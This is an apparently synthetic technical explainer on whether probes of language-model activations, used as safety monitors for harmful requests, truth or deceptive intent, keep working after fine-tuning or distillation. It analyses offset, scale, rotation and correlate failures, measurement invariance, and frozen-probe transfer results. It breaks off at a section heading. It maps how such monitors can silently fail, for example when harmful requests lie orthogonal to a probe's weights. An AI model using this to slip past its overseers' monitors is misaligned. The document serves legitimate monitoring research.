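# Whether elicitation probes for language models remain valid after fine-tuning

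## What an elicitation probe measures and what fine-tuning changes

An elicitation probe extracts information from a language model that the model's ordinary answers may not contain, such as whether a statement is true or whether a user's request is harmful. Some probes are small classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input. Others are fixed questions with a rule for scoring the answer. Someone calibrates the probe on one model (the original model) and often then applies it to a modified model, which a developer has produced by training the original further. This further training, or fine-tuning, may turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant or adapt an assistant to a narrow task. Each time, it is an open question whether the probe's score still means the same thing afterwards.

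Researchers first used these classifiers to find out where a network represents different kinds of information. As *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes, later work turned them into safety monitors that detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, partly because a probe takes far less compute to run than a second language model that checks the full text. A monitor has to keep working on later versions of the model, or its builder has to collect labels and refit it at every release.

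### Building an activation probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to its input. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) writes the update at layer ℓ as h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ)). The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is an activation vector. The activation vectors in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) contain 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into one score per vocabulary item, and these scores determine the probabilities for the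 next token.

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations at a chosen layer and token position. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects statements with trusted labels ("Paris is in France", "Paris is in Spain"), feeds each one to the model and records the activation vector h at the same place. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the last token of each statement, at layers at least 40% of the way through the network. Tsatsos, whose probes detect harmful requests, averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Researchers have not agreed on a best choice. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared classifier types, layers and token positions on Llama-3.3-70B and settled on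 logistic regression over the average of all tokens.

Before fitting, the builder usually standardises each coordinate of h, subtracting its mean over the training statements and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates merely because its values are large. Logistic regression then finds weights w and an offset b that bring 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. An alternative that needs less computation is to use the average activation of the true statements minus the average for the false ones as w. Both methods give a new statement a single score, w·h + b, once the standardisation is folded into w and b. The score changes only when h moves along w, so an activation can move any distance at right angles to w without affecting it, as Tsatsos points out.

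The last part of a probe is a threshold, the score above which it flags a case. A finished probe therefore consists of a layer, a position, a scaling, a set of weights, an offset and a threshold, all of which come from the original model.

### Ranking cases and flagging them

A small example shows how the usual measures of probe quality differ. Suppose three true statements score 1, 3 and 5, and three false ones score −2, 0 and 2. The AUC (AUROC in some papers) is the probability that a random positive case (here, a true statement) scores higher than a random negative one. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89; guessing would give 0.5. The distance between the two classes' mean scores, in units of their common standard deviation, is called d′. The means are 3 and 0 and the standard deviation is 2, so d′ is 1.5. With a threshold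 of 2.5, the probe flags two of the three true statements and none of the false ones.

Adding 3 to all six scores leaves the AUC and d′ unchanged, since both depend only on how the classes lie relative to each other. However, the threshold of 2.5 now flags all three true statements and two of the three false ones. A paper that reports a stable AUC therefore hasn't shown that the original threshold still works.

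### Instruments of other kinds

Labels are a difficulty where the builder does not know the right answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which fits a linear probe with no labels at all. Each yes-no question becomes a pair of statements, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The method subtracts the mean "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the mean "No" activation from all the "No" versions, to remove the trivial difference in the last word. A linear map followed by a sigmoid turns the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each statement is true, and training minimises

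[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all pairs. The first term penalises pairs whose probabilities fail to sum to one. Setting both to 0.5 would satisfy it, and the second term exists to rule that out. The score for a question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Nothing in the loss settles which end of the scale is "true", and for their evaluation Burns and colleagues simply took the better of the two readings.

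Averaged over ten datasets and five models, contrast-consistent search reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Adding a prefix of wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not reduce the accuracy of contrast-consistent search. The method assumes that truth is the most prominent difference left after the "Yes" and "No" means are removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) objects that some other feature may be more prominent. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tests for one possible failure by checking whether a statement and its negation receive opposed scores, and repeats the check with a meaningless marker in place of "not".

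Lenses decode a model's intermediate activations into words. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding directly to an intermediate activation, skipping the remaining layers. Belrose and colleagues found that its output was heavily biased towards certain vocabulary items in GPT-Neo-2.7B. Their tuned lens first passes the activation h through a learned map, Ah + b, fitted to make the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final output distribution. According to the model card *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the Jacobian lens uses an averaged first-order approximation of the computation between one layer and a later one.

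Other methods train a language model to describe activations in prose. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert activation vectors into a prompt beside a question such as "Is this statement true?" and train the receiving model to answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together, one to describe an activation in words and one to reconstruct the activation from that description. They warn that the descriptions can include verifiably false claims about the input. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) observes that an oracle answers in plain text with no sign of certainty. A user who wants to set a threshold must therefore also extract a probability.

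The simplest elicitation probe is a fixed question. The user can score the written answer or compare the log probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No". Burns and colleagues noticed that models lean towards particular answers, so they counted a case as positive only when its "Yes" score exceeded its "No" score by a margin γ, chosen to make half of all predictions positive. This correction raised accuracy by about five points, but γ is a threshold calibrated on one model, like the cut-off of an activation probe.

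### What a high score shows on the original model

Even before fine-tuning, a probe's high accuracy can mislead, because a classifier with enough capacity may learn the task by itself from the labels. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech and compared the results with a control task. In the control task, each word received a random tag that stayed the same at every occurrence, so a probe could solve it only by memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

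| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes score about the same on the real task, but the control shows that the larger one could have reached its score mostly by memorising. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

Control tasks have limits. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that they suit properties of single words but that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences, and truth and harmfulness are properties of sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the control contradicted the paper's other evidence about which probe was most selective, and questions the assumption that a representation cannot itself encode a random labelling. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026)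 designs one of its controls around a specific shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a reasoning chain will succeed, and early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat it, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

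*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. This inference is too strong for safety probes, because a harmful-request probe that responds to alarming vocabulary would fail on random labels and so easily pass the control. Detecting such a probe requires both a text-only baseline, which is a classifier that uses only the input's words, and hard negatives, which are negative cases that share surface features with the positives. Tsatsos uses a prompt set that pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" for this purpose.

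A probe can pass all of these checks even if the model makes no use of the information. This can happen, according to Belinkov, because the probe is trained separately, on the activations of an already trained model, without reference to how the model produces its outputs. The probe shows that the information is decodable, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from a model's representations and measured the damage to its word predictions. Probe accuracy did not correlate with the size of the damage. The evidence is mixed, though, since an earlier intervention study on subject-verb agreement, which Belinkov reviews, concluded that probes can find features the model does use. The same limit applies to lenses. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) does not treat decodability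 under the logit lens as proof that the model uses the information, and adds interventions to test whether it does.

A monitor can rely on a signal that the model never uses and still work well, as long as the signal correlates with the behaviour being monitored. Further training may break that correlation, since it can change the behaviour without changing the signal, or vice versa.

### What further training optimises

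Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example responses that people or other models wrote in advance. Preference training takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the one a rater preferred more probable relative to the other, either directly or through a learned reward model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward function grades them, and the updates raise the expected reward, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model's output probabilities. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, either by matching the teacher's full probability distribution over next tokens or by supervised fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote. DeepSeek used the second method, with 800,000 samples, to make the distilled reasoning models in Tsatsos's study. Low-rank adapters restrict how the weights may change and can be trained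 with any of these objectives. The developer keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices.

In their standard form, all of these objectives are computed from the model's outputs. None includes a term that keeps w·h + b fixed, so fine-tuning can change the activations as long as later layers compensate. How much the activations change in practice is an empirical question.

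### Three claims in one score

Someone who reports an old probe's score on a modified model may be making three different claims. The first is that the probe still ranks positive cases above negative ones. The second is that its threshold still gives the same hit and false-alarm rates. The third is that the score still measures the named construct, meaning the quantity the probe is supposed to measure (such as truth or harmfulness), rather than a label or score that stands in for it.

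A probe's accuracy on the original model does not establish its validity on the fine-tuned one. Accuracy measures how well a particular direction w, bias b and threshold classify the original model's activations h, and the fine-tuned model produces different activations h′ from the same text. For the probe to rank examples correctly, the two classes of h′ must still differ along w in the same direction. For the threshold to keep its meaning, their scores must also fall where they did before. Measurement invariance is a stricter condition, which requires equal amounts of the construct to give the same distribution of scores in both models.

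The claim about the construct can fail while the claims about ranking and threshold hold. For example, training a chat model to refuse harmful requests could make the direction w of a probe for such requests track whether the model is about to refuse. Ranking and threshold might still look excellent on the old test prompts, where the model refuses exactly the harmful requests. The error would appear only on harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

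### Frozen, fresh and realigned probes

Studies of modified models use the old probe in one of three forms, or compare these forms. A frozen probe keeps its weights, scaling and threshold unchanged. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* applies a frozen probe to model organisms, which are models that researchers have fine-tuned to have a known trait, belief or behaviour. It first checks that the probe generalises within the original model, because a probe that already fails there would provide little evidence about the effect of training.

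A fresh probe is trained on labeled activations from the modified model. If the frozen probe ranks badly and the fresh one ranks well, the information is still linearly decodable, but the old probe's weights no longer fit it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes this comparison at successive checkpoints of a reinforcement-learning run, and cautions that the gap between the two probes does not show how much of the change is rotation of the representation and how much is loss of information. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) scores both the original and fine-tuned models with both probes, for each of 30 fine-tuned personas, which separates the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the probe. A fresh probe's success does not show that the old threshold is still valid, and the probe may have picked up a different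 feature that fits the same labels.

A realigned probe lies between these two. The researcher fits a map, without labels, from the modified model's activations to the original model's coordinates, then applies the old probe to the mapped activations. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) does something similar between separate language models, applying the receiving model's existing probe to activations mapped from a donor model. It also tests a variant that uses whichever of the receiver's probes, trained at different layers, has the highest validation AUC on the mapped activations. That choice needs labelled cases, so the variant is not strictly realignment.

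## The ways a fixed probe can fail, in theory

A realigned probe works only if some map simple enough to fit connects the two models' activations. The usual candidate is an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector:

h′ = Ah + c

As before, h and h′ are the activations of one text in the original and the modified model, at the same layer and position. A and c are the same for every text. Putting h′ into the frozen probe gives the score

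s′ = w·(Ah + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h + w·c + b

Changing the activations under a fixed probe therefore has the same effect as leaving them alone and swapping the probe for another, with weights Aᵀw and constant b + w·c. Splitting the new weights into a part along w and a part u at right angles to it, Aᵀw = kw + u, turns the score into

s′ = k(w·h) + u·h + w·c + b

The offset w·c shifts every score by the same amount, and the factor k stretches or shrinks the scores. The term u·h makes the score depend on directions that the probe used to ignore, which happens when the representation rotates. Two other failures do not appear in the formula. The matrix A may flatten the direction that carried the information, and the property that the score tracks may no longer match the one the probe is named after.

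| Change | AUC of the frozen probe | Old threshold | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset along w | Unchanged | Off by the size of the offset | Recovers |
| Change of scale along w | Unchanged if k > 0, reversed if k < 0 | Usually off | Recovers |
| Rotation | Falls | Fewer hits, more false alarms, often an offset as well | Recovers |
| Loss of the information | Falls | Fewer hits, more false alarms | Falls too |
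| A correlate replaces the construct | Unchanged on cases where the two agree, lower elsewhere | Looks right on those cases only | Repeats the error unless its labels separate the two |

### How far the affine form holds

Training can change a frozen probe's score without changing any of the model's outputs. The unembedding matrix Λ turns the last activation h into output scores Λh. Suppose training replaced h by Ah, for some invertible A, and Λ by ΛA⁻¹. The outputs would stay the same, because (ΛA⁻¹)(Ah) = Λh, but the probe's score would change from w·h + b to w·Ah + b. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove the converse in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. If two models give identical output scores on every input, exactly one invertible linear map connects their last-layer activations, provided that the activations span the whole space and both output matrices have full rank. If the output layer has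 biases, the map also includes the shift c.

If A is invertible, changing the probe's score to w·A⁻¹(h′ − c) + b repairs it. The repaired probe is still linear and gives every text the same score as before the modification, so a good linear probe exists for the modified model. A new probe trained on enough labelled data from that model should do about as well.

But the theorem does not cover the usual case. Most probes take their input from middle layers, where, as Lee and Kondor say, the symmetry need not be exactly affine. Fine-tuning also changes the model's outputs, which is its purpose. Under their approximate version of the theorem, models with nearly equal outputs have nearly linearly related last-layer activations. A more realistic equation is therefore h′ = Ah + c + r, where the remainder r varies from text to text in ways that no single A and c can capture.

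The size of r has to be measured, and there is some evidence that it can be small. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), an affine map fitted without labels restored probe performance in all nine cases, whereas rotation alone accounted for about half of the drift. In some cases, Leask and Al Moubayed likewise attribute part of the poor transfer from base to fine-tuned models to simple transformations of subspaces.

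### Offset and scale

If a probe's scores are Gaussian in each class, with a mean of +1 for positive cases, −1 for negative ones and a standard deviation of 1 in both, its separation d′ is 2. With a threshold of 0, it correctly flags 84% of the positives and wrongly flags 16% of the negatives.

The AUC follows from d′. Draw one positive and one negative case at random and subtract the second score from the first. The difference is Gaussian with mean d′ and standard deviation √2, because the variances of independent quantities add. The AUC is the probability that this difference exceeds zero, so

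AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For d′ = 2 this gives 0.921.

Now suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every activation, with w·c = −1.5. The class means move to −0.5 and −2.5. The AUC stays at 0.921, but the probe now catches only 31% of the positives. The false alarm rate drops to 0.6%, so someone who watched only false alarms would think the monitor had improved. With an offset of +1.5 instead, the probe flags 99% of the positives but also 69% of the negatives.

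A new probe corrects an offset by fitting a new constant. An offset can also be corrected without labels by running the same texts through the original and fine-tuned models and subtracting the change in the mean score. The texts must be the same because the mean also depends on the share of positive cases. For example, if positive cases score +1 on average and negative cases score −1, a fall in the positive share of monitored traffic from one half to one tenth would lower the mean from 0 to −0.8, even if the model had not changed.

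A change of scale is harder to notice. With b and c both zero, s′ is ks, and a threshold of 0 gives the same classifications for any positive k. But a builder who wants few false alarms might set the threshold at 1, where the probe catches 50% of the positives and flags 2.3% of the negatives. If fine-tuning halves all scores, the probe flags only cases that used to score above 2, which are 16% of the positives and 0.1% of the negatives. If it doubles them, the probe flags 69% of the positives and 6.7% of the negatives. The AUC is 0.921 in all three cases. A negative k reverses the ranking and gives an AUC of 0.079, which would alert a builder who measured it.

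Scale also matters when a logistic probe's output is read as a probability. A score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, and doubling the score to 4 raises that to 98%, even though the case is no clearer.

### Rotation

Let Δ be the vector from the mean negative activation to the mean positive one in the modified model, and let both classes be round Gaussian clouds, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. Along the frozen weights w, the distance between the class means is w·Δ = |w||Δ| cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and Δ. The spread of the scores is σ|w| whatever the direction, because the clouds are round. Dividing one by the other gives

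d′(frozen) = (|Δ|/σ) cos θ

A fresh probe can point straight along Δ and reach |Δ|/σ. The frozen probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation that the modified model offers. For the example probe, with the midpoint between the classes still at the threshold:

| Angle | d′ | AUC | Positives caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.921 | 84% |
| 30° | 1.73 | 0.890 | 81% |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.760 | 69% |
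| 90° | 0 | 0.500 | 50% |

The cosine is flat near zero, so a fixed probe loses little separation at moderate angles. Tsatsos derives the same share but treats it only as a reference point, because the frozen probes in that study kept more separation on the distilled models than expected from the angles.

One possible reason is that real classes are not round. Suppose the scores spread by σ₁ along w and by σ₂ along the direction into which Δ has turned, with no correlation between the two. The frozen probe's separation is |Δ| cos θ/σ₁. The best linear probe uses both directions and reaches the square root of (|Δ| cos θ/σ₁)² + (|Δ| sin θ/σ₂)². The share kept is then

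1/√(1 + (σ₁/σ₂)² tan² θ)

which reduces to cos θ when the spreads are equal. At 30°, the frozen probe keeps 96% of the available separation if σ₂ is twice σ₁, and 65% if it is half. The angle by itself says rather little about the damage.

The angle also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. A few coordinates in the residual stream have very large values, and these dominate a cosine computed from raw activations. In one model family, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tsatsos found that the raw cosine between the original and distilled models' class-difference directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across the eight test folds. When each coordinate was divided by its standard deviation in the original model, the cosine was a steady 0.82.

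*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) trained separate probes before and after GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and found near-perfect AUC at both stages even though the geometry separating the classes had changed substantially. Rotation should produce this result, because a newly trained probe can fit the new direction. But the weights of two regularised probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree, as Tsatsos points out, so a low cosine similarity between the weights overstates the rotation by an unknown amount.

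The table assumed that the classes rotate about their own midpoint, but they need not. A linear map rotates activations about the origin, and the average activation may lie far from it. Suppose w has length 1 and the average activation has length 10, at right angles to w. A 10° rotation in the plane of the two can shift the average by 10 sin 10°, or 1.74, in the direction opposite to w. The AUC falls only from 0.921 to 0.918, but the share of positives caught falls from 84% to 23%, almost entirely because of this shift.

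### Movement that leaves the score unchanged

A probe's score changes only when an activation moves along w, so in a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a single probe measures one direction and does not measure the other 4,095. Lee and Kondor call the unmeasured part the probe-invisible subspace, which is the set of all vectors to which every probe in a collection assigns zero. If k probes are stacked as the rows of a matrix W, this subspace is the null space of W. Each added probe removes at most one dimension from it, so the eleven probes Lee and Kondor use in their main safety tests still leave at least 4,085 of the 4,096 dimensions unmeasured.

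A probe can therefore still work perfectly after a large overall change in a model's activations. A vector in a random direction has a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or 1/64, with w, so a random shift of length 10 would change the score by only about 0.16 if w has length 1. But the shifts from fine-tuning aren't random, and training that targets refusals may well push activations along a harmful-request probe's weights. *Beyond Fixed Directions* measures both the change in the direction that separates the classes and the drift of each example's activation without regard to labels, and notes that either could change without the other.

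The converse failure, in which the model changes but the probe's scores do not, matters more for safety. A fixed probe detects only changes along its weight vector w. A fine-tuned model could represent a new kind of harmful request entirely in directions orthogonal to w, and the probe would score those requests like harmless text.

### Loss of the information

If A is not invertible, it maps some directions to zero, so activations that differ only along those directions become identical. The remainder r can similarly obscure the difference between the classes by adding variation unrelated to them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes a training objective that pulls activations towards their reconstruction from a probe's output, and so removes whatever the probe could not recover.

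Suppose the class means in the running example shrink from ±1 to ±0.25 while the spread stays at 1. Then d′ is 0.5, the AUC is 0.638, and the frozen probe flags 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives. A rotation of about 76° about the midpoint, whose cosine is also 0.25, would give the same results. Only training a fresh probe would distinguish the two cases, because its AUC would return to 0.921 after the rotation but stay near 0.638 after the shrinkage.

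Even then, a fresh linear probe that fails does not prove that the information is gone. It may have moved to another layer or token, or taken a form that a linear classifier cannot use. Lee and Kondor built a synthetic example of the latter, in which the label depends on whether two hidden features, each +1 or −1, are equal. A linear probe scored at chance (a balanced accuracy of 0.501), while a probe that could also use squares and products of coordinates scored 1.000. A probe can also mislead if its form depends on particular coordinates. When Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates at random, a full quadratic probe carried over exactly, but one restricted to its 50 strongest terms in the old coordinates did far worse than predicting the average every time.

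### A correlate in place of the construct

The failures so far concern how well the score separates the labelled classes. The score may also track something that only correlates with the construct, such as alarming vocabulary or refusal.

To see the size of the problem, suppose the example probe responds only to a correlate, and that correlate and construct agree in a fraction q of both the positive and the negative cases. A random positive and a random negative case then carry their expected correlate values with probability q² and the opposite ones with probability (1 − q)². Otherwise the two cases have the same correlate value and the comparison is a coin toss. Adding up the possibilities gives

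AUC = 0.5 + 0.421(2q − 1)

The AUC is 0.921 on a test set where the two always agree. If they agree in only 70% of cases when the modified model is in use, the AUC on those cases is 0.669, but rerunning the old test set would still give 0.921.

Fine-tuning can lower q by changing the model's behaviour or by changing which of several correlated signals lies along w. A new probe will have the same fault if its training labels don't distinguish the construct from its correlates. The probes that Tsatsos trained on base models already had this fault, flagging 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions.

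Training can also create a new distinction that a fresh probe can detect. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on wrong answers made their activations almost linearly separable from those of honest counterparts, within the first few layers in four of five architectures. A fresh "honesty" probe that did well on such models could be detecting traces of that training, so its AUC would not show whether the original model's representation of honesty survived.

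The remedy is a set of cases where the construct and its correlate disagree. For harm and refusal, Lee and Kondor call such cases "policy mismatch". A linear combination of a risk score and a refusal score identifies them with an AUC of 0.906. Adding the product of the two scores raises the AUC to 0.976, as expected, because the combination of risk and refusal defines these cases.

### Measurement invariance

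Psychologists met the same problem when they gave one test to different groups of people. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, adopts a definition that he credits to Mellenbergh. A test score x is measurement invariant with respect to a group variable v if

F(x | ξ, v) = F(x | ξ)

for all values, where ξ is the trait that the test should measure and F is the distribution of scores. In words, once a person's trait level is known, group membership tells nothing more about the score. For a probe, the two models are the groups and ξ is the construct.

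Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the definition to language models and give the usual model of a test item:

X = α + λξ + ε

The intercept α is the part of the score that does not depend on the trait, the loading λ is how strongly the score responds to the trait, and ε is noise. Psychologists test invariance in levels, each adding a requirement to the previous one. The table lists these levels alongside the ways a probe can fail.

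| Grade | What must match | What it permits | What breaks it in a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | The traits, and which items measure each | No comparison of scores yet | A correlate in place of the construct |
| Metric, or weak | The loadings λ as well | Comparing correlations | Change of scale, rotation, loss |
| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts α as well | Comparing mean scores | Offset |
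| Strict, or residual | The variance of ε as well | Comparing rates at a fixed cut-off | More or less noise along w |

This report follows *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale*, a study comparing Polish and American respondents, on which comparisons the metric and scalar grades allow. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* says that when even the configural grade fails, either the items measure different constructs across groups or different items measure the same construct, and scores cannot be compared in either case. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) suggests that researchers may need to establish invariance before interpreting score differences between versions of one model. Lin adds that the configural and metric grades are not enough for comparing means.

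*Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems* explains that most psychological studies skip the strict grade because it has no bearing on differences in mean trait levels. But the strict grade matters for a monitor with a threshold, because noise affects how many texts cross it. Meredith shows the same problem in hiring, where equally qualified applicants have different chances of selection if scores are noisier in one group. If texts score 1 on average in both models and the threshold is 3, the probe flags 2.3% of them when the standard deviation is 1 and 9% when it is 1.5.

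AUC does not correspond to any of these grades of invariance. Extra noise lowers the AUC without changing λ or α. A change of scale multiplies λ and ε by the same factor, which violates metric invariance without changing the AUC, so equal AUCs do not establish any grade of invariance.

Meredith also gives an example that resembles the correlate failure. He analysed twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men, and the model fitted fully only when he let the intercepts and noise variances of some tests differ by sex. The men scored higher on a general-information test than expected from their estimated abilities, which he attributed to their longer education. He argues that bias in a test probably comes from traits irrelevant to what its makers wanted to measure. Alarming vocabulary could bias a harmful-request probe in the same way.

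### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The construct is unobserved in both settings, but psychologists can estimate α and λ from how several items vary together, whereas a probe yields only one score per text. If the scores of fifty true statements drop by 1.5 after fine-tuning, the intercept may have moved or the model may represent those statements as less certain, and the scores alone are consistent with both explanations. Several probes could serve as items, though probes fitted on the same statements are likely to share their errors. In practice, researchers condition on labels instead of ξ. This tests whether scores are comparable given the label, and it supports conclusions about the construct only to the extent that there is good reason to link the label to the construct.

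Meredith also assumes that the groups are drawn from a population of individuals, and a single network is not a population. The nearest equivalent treats each text as a respondent and the two models as two occasions of testing. Wu, Li and Zumbo do count "the same respondents across time" among the groups to which invariance testing applies. The noise term ε then means the variation between texts that share a label, because a given model computes essentially the same activation for a given text every time, whereas a person may answer the same item differently on another day.

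Any finding therefore applies only to the kind of text tested. Meredith warns that a test may be invariant between the sexes but not once each sex is divided by age. Similarly, a probe that is invariant on English questions may not be invariant on code or long conversations. Testing on many texts also doesn't show whether the probe would be invariant after a second fine-tuning run on different data, because only one run has been sampled.

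Sühr and colleagues write that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. Fine-tuning can cause either, and for some constructs it is unclear which has occurred.

### Whether a truth probe should follow the world or the model

Suppose a developer trains a model on documents asserting something false, and the model comes to treat it as true. Researchers who implant beliefs do this on purpose. A probe calibrated on ordinary true and false statements could then defensibly give the implanted claim a low score, if the probe is meant to measure truth in the world, or a higher score than before, if it is meant to measure what the model takes to be true.

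On the original model, it hardly matters whether the probe is judged against the facts or against the model's beliefs, because the model is right about most of the calibration statements. After training, the choice affects whether the probe appears to have failed. Suppose a test set has 50 true and 50 false statements, and training makes the model believe five of the false ones, so that the example probe scores those five like true statements. The probe's AUC against the facts falls from 0.921 to 0.879, about as much as a 34° rotation would lower it. Its AUC against the model's beliefs is still 0.921, so it tracks those beliefs as well as it did before training.

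Measuring angles or offsets cannot decide between these readings, because the activations and scores are the same in both. The choice depends on what the probe is for. A probe used to check facts should track what is true, while one used to catch a model saying what it does not believe should track the model's beliefs. In the second use, a low score would be correct if the model had learned to assert the claim without coming to represent it as true, which may happen.

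## Probes moved unchanged to released chat and distilled models

Developers often publish a base model with versions they have trained from it, so anyone can calibrate a probe on the base model and try it on the others. Tsatsos did this in October 2026 with harmful-request probes, and had found no earlier study that measured how well such a probe works on a distilled reasoning model. The frozen probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well as before, but they often flagged harmless requests that merely sound harmful. In most cases, they did this more often after distillation.

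### Eight successors of four base models

The base models are Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, where the number before "B" is the parameter count in billions. Tsatsos tested two successors of each: DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model, which had no reinforcement learning after distillation, and the chat model that the base model's developer released.

The training prompts come from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which the safe ones deliberately contain alarming words. Tsatsos merged the 18 prompt types into eight groups, putting each safe type with the unsafe type that uses the same vocabulary. In each of eight folds, Tsatsos trained the probe on seven groups and scored it on the eighth, so that it could not succeed merely because the test prompts' vocabulary had appeared in training. Tsatsos also chose the layer using only the seven training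 groups. At every layer, Tsatsos fitted a difference-of-means classifier on six of them and scored it on the seventh, in rotation, then took the layer with the best average score.

Tsatsos then applied the frozen probe to each successor. A second evaluation uses 2,474 prompts that were not used in training. Of these, 1,319 are benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 are toxic prompts, all from OR-Bench, a benchmark of excessive refusal. The other 500 are everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The OR-Bench AUC measures how well the probe separates toxic from benign prompts within OR-Bench, and the Alpaca prompts are used to count false alarms.

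| Base model | XSTest AUC on the base model | Change, distilled | Change, chat | OR-Bench AUC on the base model | Change, distilled | Change, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 0.747 | −0.010 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 | 0.669 | +0.042 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 | 0.702 | +0.011 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 | 0.840 | −0.015 | +0.011 |

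Tsatsos describes this as similar observed accuracy and does not claim equivalence. On XSTest, the 95% intervals for the distilled models extend down to −0.045 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and −0.034 for Llama-3.1-8B. These intervals are too narrow, because any two folds share six of their seven training groups and so their results are not independent. On OR-Bench, where the intervals don't have this problem, two of the distilled models show changes clearly different from zero, a gain for Llama and a loss for Qwen2.5-32B.

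Averages over folds can also hide larger drops on particular kinds of prompts. With one fixed layer per family, the XSTest changes run from −0.019 to +0.027. (Tsatsos's text gives −0.013 as the lowest value, but the detailed results list −0.019 for the distilled Llama model.) Most of the Llama loss comes from two folds, with a drop of 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy. Each fold contains only 50 or 75 prompts, so these figures are noisy, but a monitor that mostly receives one kind of request could do noticeably worse than the average across folds.

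Refitting the probes would usually have improved them little. On XSTest, a fresh probe beat the frozen one by 0.006 to 0.033 AUC across the eight successors. On OR-Bench, the difference ranged from −0.028 to +0.060. The negative value came from the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the frozen probe did better than a fresh one trained on the same prompts.

### Why the angle was a poor guide

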